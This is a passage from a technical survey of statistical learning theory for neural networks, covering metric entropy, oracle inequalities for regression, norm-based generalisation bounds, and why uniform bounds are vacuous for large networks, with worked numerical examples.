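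The functions in the packing can take enormous values, but the problem remains even when the output is bounded, as it is in the classes used for scores. Ou and Bölcskei use the result that networks with weights between −1 and 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function from [0,1] to [−1,1] with an error of at most a constant times 1/(W²L² log W). Clipping the networks' outputs to [−1,1] does not increase this error, so a net for the clipped networks is also a net for the Lipschitz functions, with a slightly larger radius. The entropy of the Lipschitz functions at radius ε is of order 1/ε. At a radius of about 1/(W²L² log W), the entropy of the clipped networks must therefore be at least of order W²L² log W, the same order that the rounding argument gives.

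The same approximation result led to a better bound for regression. Ou and Bölcskei estimate a 1-Lipschitz function on [0,1] from n noisy observations by choosing the clipped network with the lowest empirical risk. Their networks have constant width and a depth L that grows like n^(1/6). The approximation error is of order 1/L², or n^(−1/3), so its square is of order n^(−2/3). The entropy log N(ε) is of order L², or n^(1/3). For squared loss, the estimation error is of order log N(ε)/n, which is also n^(−2/3). The expected squared error is therefore at most a constant times n^(−2/3), and no method can achieve a better rate.

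The best earlier bound for such networks had an additional factor of log^6(n), which is about 7 million for a million observations. The earlier proof achieved the same approximation error with arbitrarily large weights. Such a class has no finite net in the supremum norm, so the proof had to use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a combinatorial measure of size that stays finite. Keeping the weights below 1 made it possible to use the covering argument. The improvement thus came from combining a better choice of class with the old upper bound on its covering number, and did not require the new lower bounds.

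### Different weights, the same function

The rounding argument counts settings of the weights, but different settings can give the same function. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) describes three ways this happens. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With an odd activation function such as tanh, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

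Shen uses the reorderings because they exist for every activation function. A hidden layer with d_1 units has d_1! orderings. Shen needs to cover only the networks whose biases in that layer are in descending order, which occupy 1/d_1! of the volume of the weight space. With several hidden layers, the factorials multiply.

The factorials reduce the entropy only slightly, because the entropy is the logarithm of the covering number. The 330-weight network has two hidden layers of ten units, and 10! is about 3.6 million, so the saving is 2 × log(10!), or about 30 out of 4,300. In a network with ten layers of width 1,000, with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, each hidden layer saves about 5,900 out of a total of 760 million. Shen points out that the share of the weight space that needs covering goes to zero as the width grows, and suggests that this may help explain why wide networks are easy to train. The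 relative saving in entropy also goes to zero as the width grows.

Rescaling gives a larger reduction in the example. One can go through the hidden layers in order and rescale each unit so that its largest incoming weight is 1 or −1, which leaves all other weights within the bounds. Each of the 20 hidden units then has one weight that no longer needs a fine grid. Recording which weight it is and its sign contributes 3.1 instead of 12.9 per unit, which reduces the total by about 200, or 5%. The reduction also becomes negligible for wide layers, because it comes from only one weight per unit.

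Other cases in which different weights give the same function cannot change the growth rates for the fully connected networks in Ou and Bölcskei's theorem. Their lower bound is on the number of functions that are far apart, so it already counts each function only once.

### Transformers

Many current diffusion models use *transformers*, networks that represent the input as a list of vectors and repeatedly combine these vectors using coefficients computed from the input. Each unit that combines the vectors is an *attention head*, and the length of the vectors is the *embedding dimension*. Rounding the weights also works for transformers, because a transformer's output changes continuously with its weights on a bounded set of inputs.

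Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Learning for Diffusion Models*, need covers for score networks that take a condition, such as a text prompt, as an additional input. They measure distance in the supremum norm on a bounded box, because even two linear functions with different slopes are infinitely far apart on the whole space. They assume that log N(ε) is at most C log(1/ε), where C depends on the architecture. For a transformer with L layers, M heads per layer and embedding dimension D, they cite a bound on C of order

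M · L² · D².

This has the same structure as the count for ReLU networks. If each head has its own D × D matrices, the network has on the order of MLD² weights, and the remaining factor L is the depth. With 12 layers, 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768, the expression is about one billion.

For ordinary networks, Cheng and colleagues cite a C of order LW² log(LW), which has one factor of L fewer than the count above. The two agree if the depth is at most about log(1/ε), which holds in much of this theory because depth usually grows only logarithmically. For much deeper networks constrained only by a bound on each weight, Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound shows that the C cited by Cheng and colleagues is too small.

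### Limiting norms instead of counting weights

A class can have smaller nets if it limits the combined size of the weights in a layer instead of each weight separately. In the example, suppose the absolute values of each unit's weights and bias add up to at most 1. The signals then never exceed 1, and no layer magnifies a difference in its inputs. Moving every weight by h moves the output by about 33h instead of 3,993h, so the entropy falls from 4,300 to about 2,700. More importantly, the depth no longer multiplies the logarithm.

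The entropy is still proportional to the number of weights, but an averaging argument can remove this dependence. Consider sums v_1 g_1 + … + v_m g_m, where the functions g_j are fixed and have root-mean-square size at most 1, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most A. For simplicity, suppose that they add up to exactly A. Draw k of the functions at random, choosing g_j with probability |v_j|/A, give each the sign of its coefficient, and multiply their average by A. The expected result is the original sum, and the mean squared distance from it is at most A²/k. Some draw must therefore lie within A/√k of the sum. With k = A²/ε² the distance is at most ε, and since each draw has at most 2m outcomes,

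log N(ε) ≤ (A²/ε²) · log(2m).

With averaging, the number of terms appears only inside the logarithm, but the dependence on ε is much worse. For A = 1, ε = 0.01 and ten terms, averaging gives a bound of 30,000, compared with 69 from rounding. For a million terms, the bounds are 145,000 and 18 million. The averaging argument also controls only the root-mean-square distance, so a bound in the supremum norm requires a further argument.

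Bartlett had argued in 1996 that the size of a network's weights matters more for generalisation than the number of weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended covers of the averaging kind to deep networks. They cover one layer at a time, and later layers can magnify an error by at most the product of their *spectral norms*. The spectral norm ‖A_i‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the resulting bound for classification. Up to logarithms, the excess of the expected error over a margin-based training error is at most of order

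(R/(γ√n)) · ‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ · (Σ (‖A_i‖_{2,1}/‖A_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where R bounds the length of the inputs and γ is the margin by which the correct class must win. The norm ‖A_i‖_{2,1} adds up the lengths of the weight vectors in layer i.

This formula doesn't include the number of weights, but it can still depend on the width through the norms. Suppose every layer is an orthogonal W × W matrix. Its spectral norm is 1 because it preserves lengths, its (2,1)-norm is W, and the last factor becomes L^(3/2) W. Ignoring logarithms, the square-root bound from the last section, combined with the weight count, grows like LW, so the norm-based bound is larger by a factor of √L. The norm-based bound is smaller when most of the weight in each layer is concentrated in a few units and the spectral norms stay near 1. If the spectral norms are 2, their product is 2^L.

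Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, place no limit on the width at all. Their first class consists of linear functions plus constants, with bounded coefficients. For ReLU networks, each later class consists of the sums

Σ v_k σ(f_k), with Σ |v_k| ≤ 1,

where σ is the ReLU and the functions f_k come from the previous class, together with all limits of such sums. With a suitable rescaling, the definition also covers smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Nakhleh and Nowak bound the metric entropy of these classes at every depth, in the supremum norm as well as in averaged distances. In many cases the upper bounds grow only mildly with depth. Known lower bounds for shallow ReLU networks also apply to the deep classes, and in high dimensions the powers of 1/ε in the upper and lower bounds are close.

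For ReLU networks with a single input, they prove that extra depth adds almost nothing, because the class at any depth fits inside a fixed multiple of the shallow class. The sawtooth, a standard example of the power of depth, satisfies the norm limit only when it is scaled down. A tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 needs only two ReLU units, and applying it ten times in a row gives 512 teeth with slopes of ±1,024. The slope changes by 2,048 at each of 1,023 corners, about 2.1 million in total, while the total change of slope in the shallow class is bounded by a constant. The sawtooth must therefore shrink by a factor of roughly two million. The usual examples of the power of depth thus depend on repeated magnification from layer to layer, which also produces the large entropy in Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound.

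Requiring a small norm is a strong condition because the norm can grow exponentially with depth, even when the weights are of ordinary size. For ReLU networks, Nakhleh and Nowak's norm coincides with the *path norm*, which is the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along the route. Covering the class with norms up to A at radius ε takes as many functions as covering the class with norms up to 1 at radius ε/A, so the entropy grows as a power of A, whereas in the rounding argument it grows only logarithmically with the size of the weights.

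## From a cover to an excess-risk bound in regression, 2017 to 2020

A union bound over a single net limits the gap between empirical and expected loss to a multiple of sqrt(log N(ε)/n). For squared loss, the same net gives a bound on the excess risk of order log N(ε)/n, which is much smaller when n is large. The 330-weight network in the last section has metric entropy log N(ε) = 4,300 at ε = 0.01. With a million data points, sqrt(log N(ε)/n) is 0.066 and log N(ε)/n is 0.0043. Schmidt-Hieber proved a bound of the second kind for sparse ReLU networks in a 2017 preprint, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020.

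The setting is regression with noise. Each data point consists of an input X_i in the d-dimensional unit cube and a response

Y_i = f_0(X_i) + ξ_i,

where f_0 is unknown and ξ_i is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of the input. The expected squared error of a function f is E(f(X) − f_0(X))² + σ², so its excess risk is

e(f) = E(f(X) − f_0(X))².

Denoising score matching is a regression of the same kind.

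### The oracle inequality

An *oracle inequality* compares the learned function with the one that somebody who already knew f_0 would pick from the class. Schmidt-Hieber's version assumes that σ = 1 and that f_0 and all functions in the class take values between 0 and F, with F ≥ 1. If N(ε) is at least 3, then for every a and ε between 0 and 1, the learned function f̂ satisfies

E e(f̂) ≤ (1 + a)² · [inf e(f) + F²(18 log N(ε) + 72)/(na) + 32Fε + G],

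where the infimum runs over the class. The first three terms in the brackets are the approximation, estimation and discretisation errors. The fourth, G, is the expected amount by which the empirical risk of f̂ exceeds the lowest in the class. It is zero for the empirical minimiser.

Schmidt-Hieber also proves that E e(f̂) is at least (1 − a)²G minus terms like the second and third. The excess risk is therefore also large if training stops far above the minimum. The theorem does not determine how small G is for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

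Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, extended the inequality to noise of any variance. For the empirical minimiser and functions of size at most F, they obtain

E e(f̂) ≤ 4 inf e(f) + C · [(F² + σ²) log N(ε)/n + (F + σ)ε],

with a universal constant C. They describe the proof as essentially the same as older ones from the 2000s, but they had a reason to write it out. Suzuki had noticed that an early version of Schmidt-Hieber's proof applied a uniform bound incorrectly when deriving the risk of the learned function.

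### How the proof works

Let e_n(f) be the average of (f(X_i) − f_0(X_i))² over the sample, and let b be the largest possible value of |f(x) − f_0(x)|. The proof first compares e(f̂) with e_n(f̂). It uses a second, independent sample X′_1, …, X′_n, as in symmetrisation. The mean of (f̂ − f_0)² over this second sample equals e(f̂) on average, so it is enough to compare two sample averages.

Now replace f̂ by its nearest representative f_J in the net. Each square changes by at most 2bε, so the difference between the two averages changes by at most 4bε. What remains is the average over i of g_J(X_i, X′_i), where

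g_j(x, x′) = (f_j(x′) − f_0(x′))² − (f_j(x) − f_0(x))².

For a fixed j, these n terms are independent and have mean zero. But the index J depends on the data, so the proof has to bound the sums for all N(ε) representatives at once.

Some of these sums fluctuate much less than others. The variance of g_j is at most twice the fourth moment of f_j − f_0, and

E(f_j(X) − f_0(X))⁴ ≤ b² · E(f_j(X) − f_0(X))² = b² e(f_j).

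A representative with a small excess risk therefore has a small variance. The proof divides the j-th sum by r_j, the larger of √e(f_j) and b · sqrt(log N(ε)/n). After this division, the variance per data point is at most 2b² for every representative.

Hoeffding's inequality would ignore this, since it uses only the range of the variables. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. If U_1, …, U_n are independent with mean zero, |U_i| ≤ M, and variances that add up to V, then

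P(|Σ U_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2V + 2Mt/3)).

Here V is at most 2b²n, and the lower limit on r_j keeps M below b · sqrt(n/log N(ε)). If t is a multiple of b · sqrt(n log N(ε)), the exponent is a multiple of −log N(ε), so for a large enough multiple the union bound over all N(ε) representatives gives a small probability. Without the lower limit on r_j, representatives with almost no excess risk would make M too large. The published proof omitted a factor F from this limit. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023) restored it in *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"* and confirmed that the conclusion still holds.

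Multiplying by r_J again gives, apart from terms of order b² log N(ε)/n and bε,

E e(f̂) ≤ E e_n(f̂) + c · b · sqrt(log N(ε)/n) · sqrt(E e(f̂)),

with a numerical constant c. The unknown risk now appears on both sides. Since a product uv is at most u²/2 + v²/2, the last term is at most half of E e(f̂) plus c²b² log N(ε)/(2n). Moving the half to the left and doubling gives

E e(f̂) ≤ 2 E e_n(f̂) + a constant times (b² log N(ε)/n + bε).

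It remains to bound e_n(f̂), which differs from the empirical risk because it measures the distance to f_0 and not to the noisy responses. The empirical minimiser fits the responses at least as well as any fixed f in the class, and expanding the squares gives

E e_n(f̂) ≤ e(f) + E (2/n) Σ ξ_i (f̂(X_i) − f_0(X_i)).

The last term measures how much f̂ has fitted the noise, and it would be zero for a function chosen in advance. The proof again replaces f̂ by f_J. For fixed inputs, the j-th sum divided by sqrt(n e_n(f_j)) is Gaussian with variance σ². Hayakawa and Suzuki show that the largest of N(ε) squares of such variables has an expected value of at most 4σ²(log N(ε) + 1). The noise term is therefore at most about 4σ · sqrt((log N(ε) + 1)/n) · sqrt(E e_n(f̂)), and solving for E e_n(f̂) as before gives

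E e_n(f̂) ≤ 2e(f) + 16σ²(log N(ε) + 1)/n + 4(σ + F)ε.

The two doublings explain the factor 4 in front of the approximation error.

### The Bernstein condition

The bound on the fourth moment improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. Because of it, a function with excess risk e has a gap of order b · sqrt(e · log N(ε)/n), which shrinks along with e. If the approximation error is negligible, training can return such a function only if the gap is at least as large as e, so e must be at most of order b · sqrt(e · log N(ε)/n). Squaring both sides and dividing by e shows that e is at most of order b² log N(ε)/n.

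The same argument works for other losses that satisfy a similar bound. Let Z_f be the excess loss of f on one data point, meaning its loss minus the loss of the true function. The *Bernstein condition* requires a constant c_1 such that

E Z_f² ≤ c_1 · E Z_f for every f in the class.

For squared loss with responses and functions between 0 and 1, the proof takes a few lines. The excess loss factorises:

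Z_f = (f(X) − Y)² − (f_0(X) − Y)² = (f(X) − f_0(X)) · (f(X) + f_0(X) − 2Y).

The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so E Z_f² ≤ 4e(f). Given X, the mean of Y is f_0(X), so the second factor has conditional mean f(X) − f_0(X). This gives E Z_f = e(f), so the condition holds with c_1 = 4.

With Gaussian noise, the second factor is f(X) − f_0(X) − 2ξ, which is unbounded. Its conditional second moment is still at most b² + 4σ², so the Bernstein condition holds with that constant. But the form of Bernstein's inequality above requires bounded variables, so Schmidt-Hieber's proof treats the noise separately. For score networks, the condition is harder to prove, and the first published attempt contained an error.

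*Nearly Optimal Learning using Sparse Deep ReLU Networks* (2021) combines the condition with a net in one inequality. If |Z_f − E Z_f| ≤ c_2 for every f, then for any u > 0 the probability that some f in the class satisfies

E Z_f − (sample average of Z_f) > 4 · sqrt(u · (E Z_f + u))

is at most N(u) exp(−nu/(2c_1 + 2c_2/3)), where N(u) counts a net for the excess losses. If f_0 belongs to the class, the sample average is at most zero for the empirical minimiser, and solving for E Z_f shows that its excess risk is at most 17u. In the bounded example, c_1 = 4 and c_2 = 2, so the excess risk is at most about 158 log(N(u)/η)/n with probability at least 1 − η.

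As with chaining, the better rate gives a smaller bound only for large samples. If we ignore η and the radius, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.4 · sqrt(log N/n), which is smaller than the better-rate bound of 158 log N/n until n exceeds about 12,500 log N. For an entropy log N of 4,300, this threshold is about 54 million data points.

The fast rate is impossible for some losses. Suppose that Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ and 0 otherwise, and that the class contains only the constants 0 and 1. Under absolute loss, the better constant is 1 if γ is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the wrong choice has an excess risk of 2|γ|. The excess loss of the wrong constant on a single data point is always 1 or −1, so its second moment is 1 however small γ is, and no constant c_1 makes the second moment at most c_1 times the excess risk for all γ. With n observations, nobody can reliably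 tell whether γ is 0.5/√n or −0.5/√n, so the worst-case excess risk is at least of order 1/√n.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) proves the corresponding result for classes of neural networks. Every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least a constant times n^(−1/2) for absolute loss and at least a constant times n^(−1) for squared loss. The paper's upper bounds for empirical minimisers have essentially the same dependence on n.

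The coin example also shows why the oracle inequality multiplies the approximation error by more than 1. Under squared loss, the true function is the constant 1/2 + γ, which isn't in the class, and both candidates have an excess risk near 1/4. The worse candidate's excess risk is 2|γ| higher, which is again of order 1/√n. An inequality with an estimation error of order 1/n can therefore hold only if it multiplies the approximation error by more than 1. In Schmidt-Hieber's version, the estimation error grows like 1/a as the factor (1 + a)² approaches 1.

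Bos (2024) explains in *Risk bounds for deep learning* why the proof for squared loss does not carry over to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The expected cross-entropy is infinite if the learned function assigns probability zero to a class that can occur, and an exact empirical minimiser can do this even when the labels are fair coin flips. Bos's bounds therefore use a truncated version of the loss.

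### Choosing the radius and the network size

Since the entropy of a network class depends only weakly on the radius, Schmidt-Hieber sets ε = 1/n. The discretisation error is then of order 1/n, no larger than the estimation error, and the log(1/ε) in the entropy becomes log n. For the 330-weight network and a million data points, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the entropy from 4,300 to about 7,300. This increases the estimation error by 70% but reduces the discretisation error by a factor of 10,000.

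Choosing the network size requires a bound on the approximation error. Schmidt-Hieber uses networks that approximate local Taylor polynomials. For a function of smoothness β, place a grid of about K points in the cube, with neighbouring points about K^(−1/d) apart. Near each grid point, a Taylor polynomial matches the function up to a multiple of K^(−β/d), and tent-shaped weights blend the polynomials into one function. This construction requires multiplication, which a network can do once it can compute x(1 − x). That function is an infinite sum of triangle waves, and a ReLU network can compute each wave from the previous one. Stopping after m waves leaves an error of at most 2^(−m), so a depth of order log n is enough, and all weights can stay between −1 and 1.

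The squared approximation error is thus of order K^(−2β/d). The network has about K log n non-zero weights and depth log n, so its entropy at radius 1/n is of order K log³ n. Ignoring logarithms, the excess risk is at most of order

K^(−2β/d) + K/n.

The two terms are equal when K = n^(d/(2β+d)), which gives the rate

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For d = 2 and β = 2, the best size is K = n^(1/3) and the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the bound takes 2.8 times as much data. With a million data points, ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms are as follows.

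| K | Squared approximation error | K/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

No method can achieve a better rate than n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for all functions of smoothness β, so least-squares networks are optimal up to the factor log³ n. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that most of this factor is an artefact of the proof, and Ou and Bölcskei removed the logarithms for Lipschitz functions of one variable. *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) treats networks with more weights than the theory needs. Their rate is optimal except for an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, caused by the metric-entropy bound.

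The constants are far too large for practical use. With a million data points, log³ n alone is about 2,600. For d = β = 2 and K = 100, Schmidt-Hieber's construction allows up to 1.1 billion non-zero weights, although he did not try to keep this number small.

This rate is too slow to be useful in high dimensions. For 3,072 input coordinates and β = 2, halving the bound takes 2^769 times as much data. Schmidt-Hieber therefore assumes that f_0 is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables. If f_0 is a sum of d functions of one variable, the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)) log³ n, and the exponent no longer depends on d. The oracle inequality stays the same, and only the approximation error changes, because a much smaller network now suffices. Wavelet estimators, which are built from a standard set of localised basis functions, can't exploit this structure in general. Schmidt-Hieber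 proves that their rate is no better than n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for functions of the form h(x_1 + … + x_d), where h has smoothness β ≤ 1.

Hayakawa and Suzuki give a more extreme example, piecewise constant functions on [0,1] with a bounded number of jumps. Small networks approximate these so well that the excess risk is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors. Any estimator that depends linearly on the responses, such as kernel ridge regression, has a worst-case risk of at least order n^(−1/2). This is because a linear method performs no better on a class than on the set of all averages of its members, and averages of step functions include far more complicated functions.

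### Closeness at every point

The final bound is on the mean-square error, so the learned function can still be far from f_0 at some points. If the error is a single bump of height t whose sides have slope 1, the bump occupies a fraction of the cube of order t^d, and the mean-square error is about t^(2+d). In ten dimensions, a bump of height 0.1 gives a mean-square error of about 10^(−12), ignoring constants.

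Older estimators such as splines are sums of fixed basis functions with fitted coefficients, which makes it easier to control their largest error. Neural networks lack this structure. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, instead uses *adversarial training*, which replaces the loss at each input X_i by the largest loss at any point within distance h of X_i. A large error at a point x then counts at every input within h of x. If the data density is bounded away from zero, the probability of such inputs is at least of order h^d, where d is the input dimension. A small adversarial error with a fixed h therefore implies a small error everywhere.

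The ordinary form of adversarial training does not work for regression, because it compares f(x′) at a shifted point x′ with the response Y_i at the original point. Imaizumi constructs a case in which the mean-square error stays above a positive constant with probability at least 1/2, however large the sample is. The corrected method first computes a preliminary estimate of f_0, for example by averaging the responses of nearby inputs, and compares f(x′) with this estimate at x′. For networks of width W and depth L, the expected squared supremum error is then at most a constant times

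h^(−d) · [(WL)² log(WL) log n/n + (WL)^(−4β/d) + h^(−d) ζ²],

where ζ² bounds the expected squared supremum error of the preliminary estimate. With a suitable network size and an optimal preliminary estimate, the result is n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate in the supremum norm. But the preliminary estimate must already be accurate at every point, so the network inherits its guarantee from another method.

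Ordinary least squares can do worse. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks in a certain range of sizes, the worst-case expected supremum error is at least of order n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth f_0 is. They assume evenly spread inputs, bounded noise, bounded weights and a common limit on the slopes of the learned functions. The slope limit rules out wild oscillations as the cause. Some of these networks are still optimal in mean square. For d = 10 and β = 2, their root-mean-square error falls like n^(−1/7), while their supremum error falls no faster than n^(−1/11). Halving the root-mean-square error therefore takes 128 times as much data, compared with at least 2,048 times as much for the supremum error.

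The bump calculation gives an upper bound in the same example. A function with bounded slopes and root-mean-square error δ has a supremum error of at most order δ^(2/(2+d)), which here is only n^(−1/42). The true rate could lie anywhere between n^(−1/42) and n^(−1/11). If the learned functions also have bounded higher derivatives, narrow bumps can't be as high, so the supremum error is closer to the root-mean-square error. ReLU networks generally have corners, so this doesn't apply to them. Ding and colleagues therefore study smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and prove that least-squares networks with these activations can converge faster in the supremum norm when f_0 is a composition of functions of few variables. In their simulations, these networks also have substantially smaller errors than ReLU networks, both in the supremum norm and in mean square.

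## Why the bounds are vacuous for large networks, 2017 to 2026

A bound is *vacuous* if it is larger than the maximum possible loss. Most of the work in this section concerns classifiers, whose error rate can't exceed 1, so any bound above 1 is vacuous.

For a classifier with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, log N(ε) is about 21 million if each weight contributes 12.9 to the entropy, as in the 330-weight example. The union bound over a net then limits the gap between training error and expected error to about 14.6. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about a billion images. The faster rate for squared loss doesn't help, since log N(ε)/n is 426. By the same arithmetic, a score network with 100 million weights has an entropy of 1.3 billion, so log N(ε)/n stays above 1 until there are 1.3 billion data points.

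### Networks that fit random labels

The bounds would stay vacuous even with a smaller net or a sharper inequality, as shown by an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 images for training. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table gives the results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

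| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

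All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, without any tuning of its settings for this task. Networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set when Gaussian noise replaced the photographs.

A bound that depends only on the class and on n must hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. Under that distribution every classifier has an expected error of 0.9, yet the small Inception network had a training error of zero. Any valid bound of this kind must therefore allow a gap of about 0.9 between training and expected error for this class and sample size. With true labels, the gap was 0.14. A tighter estimate of the class's size cannot bring the bound near 0.14, because the size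 is the same for both sets of labels.

The number of weights doesn't explain the differences between networks either. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has only 5% more weights than the small Inception network, but its generalization gap is 0.48 when trained on true labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a much smaller network can fit any labels. For n distinct inputs with d coordinates, one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough. To build the network, one chooses a direction a along which all the projections a·x_i differ, and numbers the inputs in increasing order of projection. The network has n hidden units of the form max{0, a·x − b_j}, with b_j just below the j-th projection. The first input activates only the first unit, so that unit's outgoing weight can be set to give the right output. The second input activates the first two units, so the second outgoing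 weight can correct the first unit's output there, and so on. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

The outgoing weights in this construction can be very large when two projections nearly coincide. This suggests measuring the size of the weights instead of counting them, and after 2016 many researchers looked for a norm that gradient descent keeps small on real data. The puzzle was still open when the paper reappeared as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

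In the original experiments, weight decay, which explicitly limits the weights, stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, but the small Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit them. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on them.

### Where the looseness comes from

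The large number of weights is one reason the bounds are vacuous. Another is that norm-based bounds multiply the layers' spectral norms, each of which is the most that layer can stretch a vector. A vector is stretched by the full product only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Real inputs are usually stretched far less, and the gap can grow exponentially with depth.

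*Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, gives a bound that avoids the product. The bound depends on how much the network magnifies small changes around the actual training points, and it grows only polynomially with depth. But a ReLU unit switches on or off when its input crosses zero, which changes how the network magnifies signals passing through the unit. The proof rules out such switches by requiring every unit's input to stay away from zero, so the bound contains the inverse of the smallest input magnitude. In some trained networks this magnitude is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the bound undefined.

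The supremum norm also loosens the bound, because it measures distance over every input in the domain, and almost every point of a 3,072-dimensional cube looks like static. Measuring distance only on the sample excludes these inputs, but the random-label experiment shows that this isn't enough for networks of this size. If a class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, the Rademacher complexity of its losses is 1/2. The symmetrisation bound is twice that, or 1, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

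Finally, the union bound accounts for functions that training never returns. The class contains networks that fit the training images perfectly and fail on all others, but gradient descent doesn't find them when the labels are real. A bound could exclude these networks if we knew which part of the class training can reach.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Norm-based bounds are meant to describe that part of the class. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how these bounds change with the sample size. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST handwritten digits, using one image per step. They stopped training each network once it classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

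As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). But the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Both quantities appear in the numerators of the bounds, and their growth outweighed the division by √n. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues (in a version that measures weights from their initial values) and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by 63% while the bounds became almost five times as large.

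The growth depends on the settings:

| Setting | Norm-based bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one image per step | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Same, 32 images per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) |

With 32 images per step, the bounds improved as data were added, but more slowly than the networks did. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, using more images per step lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly. A bound that explained generalisation should not move in the opposite direction from the error.

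Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to rescue the bounds. A larger margin makes the norm-based term smaller, but the term still grew like n^0.48 with the median margin, which counts half of the training images as errors. Measuring distances from a point other than the initial weights would not help much, because networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The norms also grew under squared loss, at a rate of at least n^0.3, so cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger weights, was not the cause.

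Bounds that count weights don't have this defect. The class stays the same as data are added, so the bounds fall as n grows, even if they start from values like 14.6.

### Accurate classifiers with vacuous uniform bounds

These measurements could mean that theorists had chosen the wrong norms. To rule out this explanation in at least some cases, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the smallest class to which a uniform bound could apply. Given a collection of possible training samples with total probability at least 1 − η, the class contains only the functions that the training procedure returns on those samples. The *tightest uniform bound* is the largest gap |R(f) − R_n(f)| over all functions f in this class and all samples in the collection, with the collection chosen to make this largest gap as small as possible.

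They then constructed cases in which these functions are accurate but the tightest bound is close to 1. The simplest case uses a linear classifier. Each input has an informative part, which can be a single coordinate equal to 2y/√n for the label y = ±1, and D coordinates of independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/D. All weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which adds y_i x_i to the weights for each of the n training points. The weight on the informative coordinate becomes 2√n, and the weights on the noise coordinates become Σ y_i v_i, where v_i is the noise vector of the i-th training point.

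For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the outputs are easy to work out. If the product of an output and its correct label is positive, the classification is correct.

- On a new point, the informative coordinate contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32 · sqrt(n/D), or about 1, because the new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to those in the sample. The test error is about 0.004%.
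- On a training point, the point's own noise vector is part of the weights and contributes its squared length, about 32. The result is about 36.
- On a training point whose noise vector has been reversed, the same term contributes −32. The result is about −28, so the classifier gets the point wrong.

Let S be the training sample, and let S′ be the same sample with every noise vector negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. But the classifier trained on S misclassifies every point in S′.

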